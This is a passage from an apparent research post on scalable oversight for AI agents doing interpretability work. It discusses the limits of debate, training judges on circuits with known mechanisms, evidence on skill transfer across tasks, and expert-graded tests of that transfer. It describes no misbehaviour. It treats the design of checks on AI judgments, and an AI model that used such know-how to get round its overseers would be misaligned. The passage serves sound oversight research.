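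Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate suits every kind of argument. It suits a chain of deductions, where one wrong step refutes the conclusion. In the example of the ten explanations, the estimate that each has a 20% chance of error may be accurate. A critic could object that all ten might fail together, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely that is, and seeing both sides doesn't make the estimate easy.

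### Training on easier tasks

The remaining option is to train agents on judgements that people can check and hope the skill transfers. Training could start with the transformers in *InterpBench*, whose circuits are known. An agent could learn to tell right explanations of these circuits from wrong ones, then judge explanations of GPT-2.

Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that transfer depends on how the new task differs from the training task. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that models trained on easy problems usually improved on harder ones of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage training schedule improved it considerably. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to organise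 one-dimensional data into search trees. This helped only weakly with two-dimensional trees, which need a skill the models hadn't practised. However, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that transfer between difficulty levels was also limited, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

None of these experiments involved research, and larger models may transfer skills better. But judging a natural circuit looks more like a different task than a harder version of judging a built one. A judge trained on *InterpBench* would only have seen networks with a single planned mechanism, so it would have had no practice in recognising when several explanations fit equally well.

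Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. A lab would train an agent with supervision from non-experts, then have experts grade the result. It could also test the model on research finished after its training data ends, where the outcome is known but the model can't have memorised it. Both tests would work for many parts of an interpretability project, such as judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. They are harder to use for judging explanations of mechanism, because experts revise their own accounts, as they did for head 10.7.
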